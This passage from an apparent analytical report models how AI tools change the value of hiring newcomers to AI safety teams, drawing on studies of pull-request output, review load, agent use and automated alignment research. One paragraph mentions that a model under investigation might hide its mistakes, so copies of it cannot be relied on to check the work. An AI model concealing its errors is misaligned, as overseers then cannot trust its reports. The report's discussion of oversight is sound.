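AI can also answer questions that newcomers would otherwise take to colleagues. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) now handle much of that work. If AI halved the mentoring load in the central case, the best number of newcomers would rise from 15 or 16 to 30 or 31. But asking AI instead may reduce contact between colleagues. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described each question put to the AI as a lost chance for people to work together. Newcomers need that contact to learn whom to trust and how the team makes decisions.

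The evidence that AI helps newcomers start faster is stronger than the evidence that it halves the whole ramp-up. If AI halves only the first month, when newcomers set up their tools and find their way around, ramp-up takes two and a half months instead of three. That would still raise the best number of newcomers to 28 and the gain from 3.6 staff-months to almost 12.

### A company that set out to double its output

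In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the attempt through records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, with colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a control for anything that affected everyone.

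Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer adopted AI and grew further with use. By the tenth month after the announcement, active developers were making 2.09 times as many pull requests as before it, but He and colleagues attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, perhaps partly because of better models and automated reviewers, so the total effect of AI could be anywhere from 1.46 to 2.09 times. Changes also became larger on average, so developers probably had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

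The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output between their first and ninth months of use, while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people used AI more. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in codebases created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. A safety team that relies on old, complicated tools may therefore gain less than one that can start afresh.

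The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before or around the announcement | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

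The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They had no data on defects or incidents, though, and a company selling customer-support software can accept some mistakes that a safety team can't. A safety team that kept its old standard of human review would need more hours for reviewing, most of them from experienced members.

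### Do experienced people gain more?

If AI raises everyone's output by the same proportion, the model's best number of newcomers stays the same. The number falls if experienced members gain more than newcomers do.

He and colleagues found that adoption raised output by 27 percent for ordinary engineers, 42 percent for senior ones and 39 percent for staff engineers, the next rank up. These differences were not statistically significant. In DX's data from more than 20,000 developers, new hires who used AI daily produced up to 55 percent more than longer-serving colleagues who used it less. That advantage would disappear in a team whose experienced members also use AI every day, as they probably do at a frontier company.

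Those are counts of changes, and people who judge the quality of the work see a larger difference. Hiring managers and research leads told MATS Research that senior engineers use AI tools far better than juniors. Seniors recognise badly designed code and tell the AI how to fix it, whereas juniors often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite the result. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

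Open-source records give this view some support. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) studied 9,427 pull requests written by AI agents. Developers who had contributed little to a project were more likely to merge an agent's work without running any automated checks, while its main contributors more consistently required the work to pass them. A company can make such checks compulsory, but it's harder to get newcomers to notice a bad design that passes every check.

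Estimates of how much experienced people gain are rising, but they vary widely. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) let developers use AI on a random half of their tasks. Ten developers who had taken part in an earlier study finished 18 percent faster with AI, and 47 who were new to the research finished 4 percent faster. Both results were compatible with no effect. The true speedup was probably larger, because some keen AI users refused to take part and 30 to 50 percent of participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The gap between the groups isn't evidence about new hires, because the developers who were new to the research were working on their own existing projects.

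METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the typical respondent thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew that developers in an earlier METR experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It used AI models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of working days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. On three-quarters of the days, the estimate was below 12 hours. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved, because people would have built less without AI.

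METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated the gain at Anthropic from the company's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI agents. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic formula gives a gain of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8 times. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 to allow for wordier code and less useful projects, though others at METR disagree.

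The gain depends heavily on the share of time spent coding. Houck and colleagues found that the average developer spends only 25 to 30 percent of the day writing, testing and debugging code. With that share, the same formula gives a gain of 1.7 to 1.9 times. Researchers at Anthropic may well code more than the average developer, so it is reasonable to try a case in which experienced members' output doubles. None of these estimates compares experienced members with recent arrivals at the same company.

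### Three cases in the model

The cases below again assume a six-month crunch and a team of 40. A staff-month now means the work an experienced member does in a month with the team's AI tools.

Faster learning helps most. If AI cuts ramp-up from three months to six weeks, every newcomer learns as fast as the engineers from the same company in the earlier calculation. The best number of newcomers is then 40, the mentoring cap, for a gain of almost 40 staff-months.

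In the second case, AI doubles what experienced members produce but does nothing for newcomers, so each hour of teaching displaces twice as much work as before. A newcomer produces 0.1 times as much as an experienced colleague during ramp-up and 0.375 times as much afterwards, half the earlier values. After teaching and supervision, that leaves 0.225 staff-months over the whole crunch, but coordination with the 40 existing members takes 1.2, so nobody should join.

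A much smaller advantage would be enough, since the first newcomer stops adding anything once experienced members gain 19 percent more from AI than newcomers do. Even the statistically uncertain difference between senior and ordinary engineers in He's data, about 12 percent, would cut the best number of newcomers from 15 or 16 to 5.

In the third case, newcomers produce more AI-assisted work than they can judge for themselves. Supervision after ramp-up might then rise from four hours a week to ten, or from 0.1 to 0.25 of a 40-hour week. As found earlier, even the first newcomer adds nothing at 0.25. If supervision only doubled, as the number of pull requests per reviewer did in He's study, the best number of newcomers would be 5 or 6.

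| What AI changes | Best number of newcomers | Net gain (staff-months) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's output, equally | 15 or 16 | 3.6 |
| Ramp-up falls from 3 months to 1.5 | 40 (the mentoring cap) | 39.6 |
| Experienced members' output doubles, newcomers' stays the same | 0 | 0 |
| Later supervision rises from 0.1 to 0.25 | 0 (the first one breaks even) | 0 |
| Ramp-up falls to 1.5 months and supervision rises to 0.25 | 30 or 31 | 14.0 |
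| Ramp-up falls to 2.5 months, supervision rises to 0.2, and experienced members gain 10% more than newcomers | 7 | 0.7 |

The last row combines milder versions of all three changes and seems closer to the evidence than any of the extreme cases. The number falls in that row, but only because two modest disadvantages slightly outweigh one modest advantage, so better data on any of the three could reverse the result.

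Some of these results also depend on the assumption that newcomers coordinate with everyone. Under the power rule from open-source projects, the second case still supports adding no newcomers, while the gain in the third ranges from negligible with three newcomers to about 8 staff-months with 40. If 15 newcomers work in three separate groups with one contact each, they still add about 2 staff-months when only experienced members' output doubles, and almost 17 when supervision rises to 0.25. These figures don't subtract the time needed to combine the groups' work. Dividing the work well can therefore offset much of AI's negative effect on the case for hiring.

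### Agents in place of newcomers

A team short of staff could also run more agents, which can start the same day and work in many copies at once. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May.

These figures cover research and engineering in general. The companies don't appear to have published the share of their safety research that agents do. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. According to Fortune, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, and researchers rarely handed over high-level planning.

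The clearest safety example is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which tested whether the company's models could speed up research on their own alignment. Agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

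The comparison favors the agents somewhat, since two people working ordinary hours for a week put in only about 80 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not fully carry over to full-sized production models. But the agents designed every experiment, at about $22.50 an hour. A newcomer in their first months would find that hard to match on a safety problem with a clear score.

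We can compare agents and newcomers by how many staff-months they add. If a safety team of 40 used agents at OpenAI's rate, it would run 744 agent-months of work during a six-month crunch, and a tenth more use would add about 74. In the central case, 15 newcomers add 3.6 staff-months. The extra agent use would match that if each agent-month were worth 5 percent of an experienced member's month, after subtracting the time people spend directing and checking the agents. If the 15 newcomers worked in separate groups, they would add 23.4 staff-months, and each extra agent-month would have to be worth about 31 percent to match them.

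Five percent seems easy to reach for well-defined work if the company has spare computing power. Thirty-one percent is more doubtful, because a team probably gives agents the most suitable tasks first, so extra agent time would go to less suitable ones. Shah's 2025 guess that extra people were worth about ten times as much as extra computing power may no longer hold, now that computing power can run agents.

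Agents also compete with newcomers for work, and the more clearly a team can describe a task, the less it needs a new person to do it. Replicating a result is among the easiest tasks to hand to a newcomer, but AI systems have become good at it too. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published result from the original code and data, success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent fifteen months later.

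### Who directs and checks the agents?

The best argument for still hiring people is that agents produce more work than the existing team can read. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. A newcomer who checks agents' results, restarts failed runs and spots when an agent has misunderstood its instructions could free an experienced member for harder decisions. Each person would also direct several agents, so one capable recruit might accomplish much more than before.

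A safety team investigating whether a model hides its mistakes has a further reason to want people in this role, because it can't rely entirely on copies of that model to check the investigation. Automated review is useful but incomplete. Anthropic found that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, which suggests that people and AI systems catch different mistakes.

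However, checking requires judgement that newcomers may not have. In METR's earlier experiment, outside contractors' marks for finished work agreed with one another far less than the maintainers' marks did. At the company He and colleagues studied, human reviewers handled most of their extra load by approving work without comments. Adding inexperienced reviewers could produce more such approvals. Choosing which experiments to run is even harder, and Anthropic says people still do it better than Claude.

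Even that advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic identified 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, then gave Claude the same starting point and asked it to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model the previous November. The sample includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement overall. But newcomers presumably choose badly more often than experienced researchers.

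Hiring newcomers as reviewers saves time only if the team can act on their approvals without checking them again. Suppose AI agents produce ten results that each take an hour to check, and a newcomer refers only the two doubtful ones to an experienced colleague. The colleague spends two hours checking instead of ten. If the colleague has to recheck all ten, the team has saved no time and has also spent time teaching the newcomer.

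Before a crunch, a company could test how well newcomers can review agents' results by planting errors in a batch and giving the same batch to recent arrivals and experienced members. If the recent arrivals find nearly as many errors, hiring reviewers is worthwhile. If they miss most of the serious ones, the team would do better to free its experienced members from other duties.
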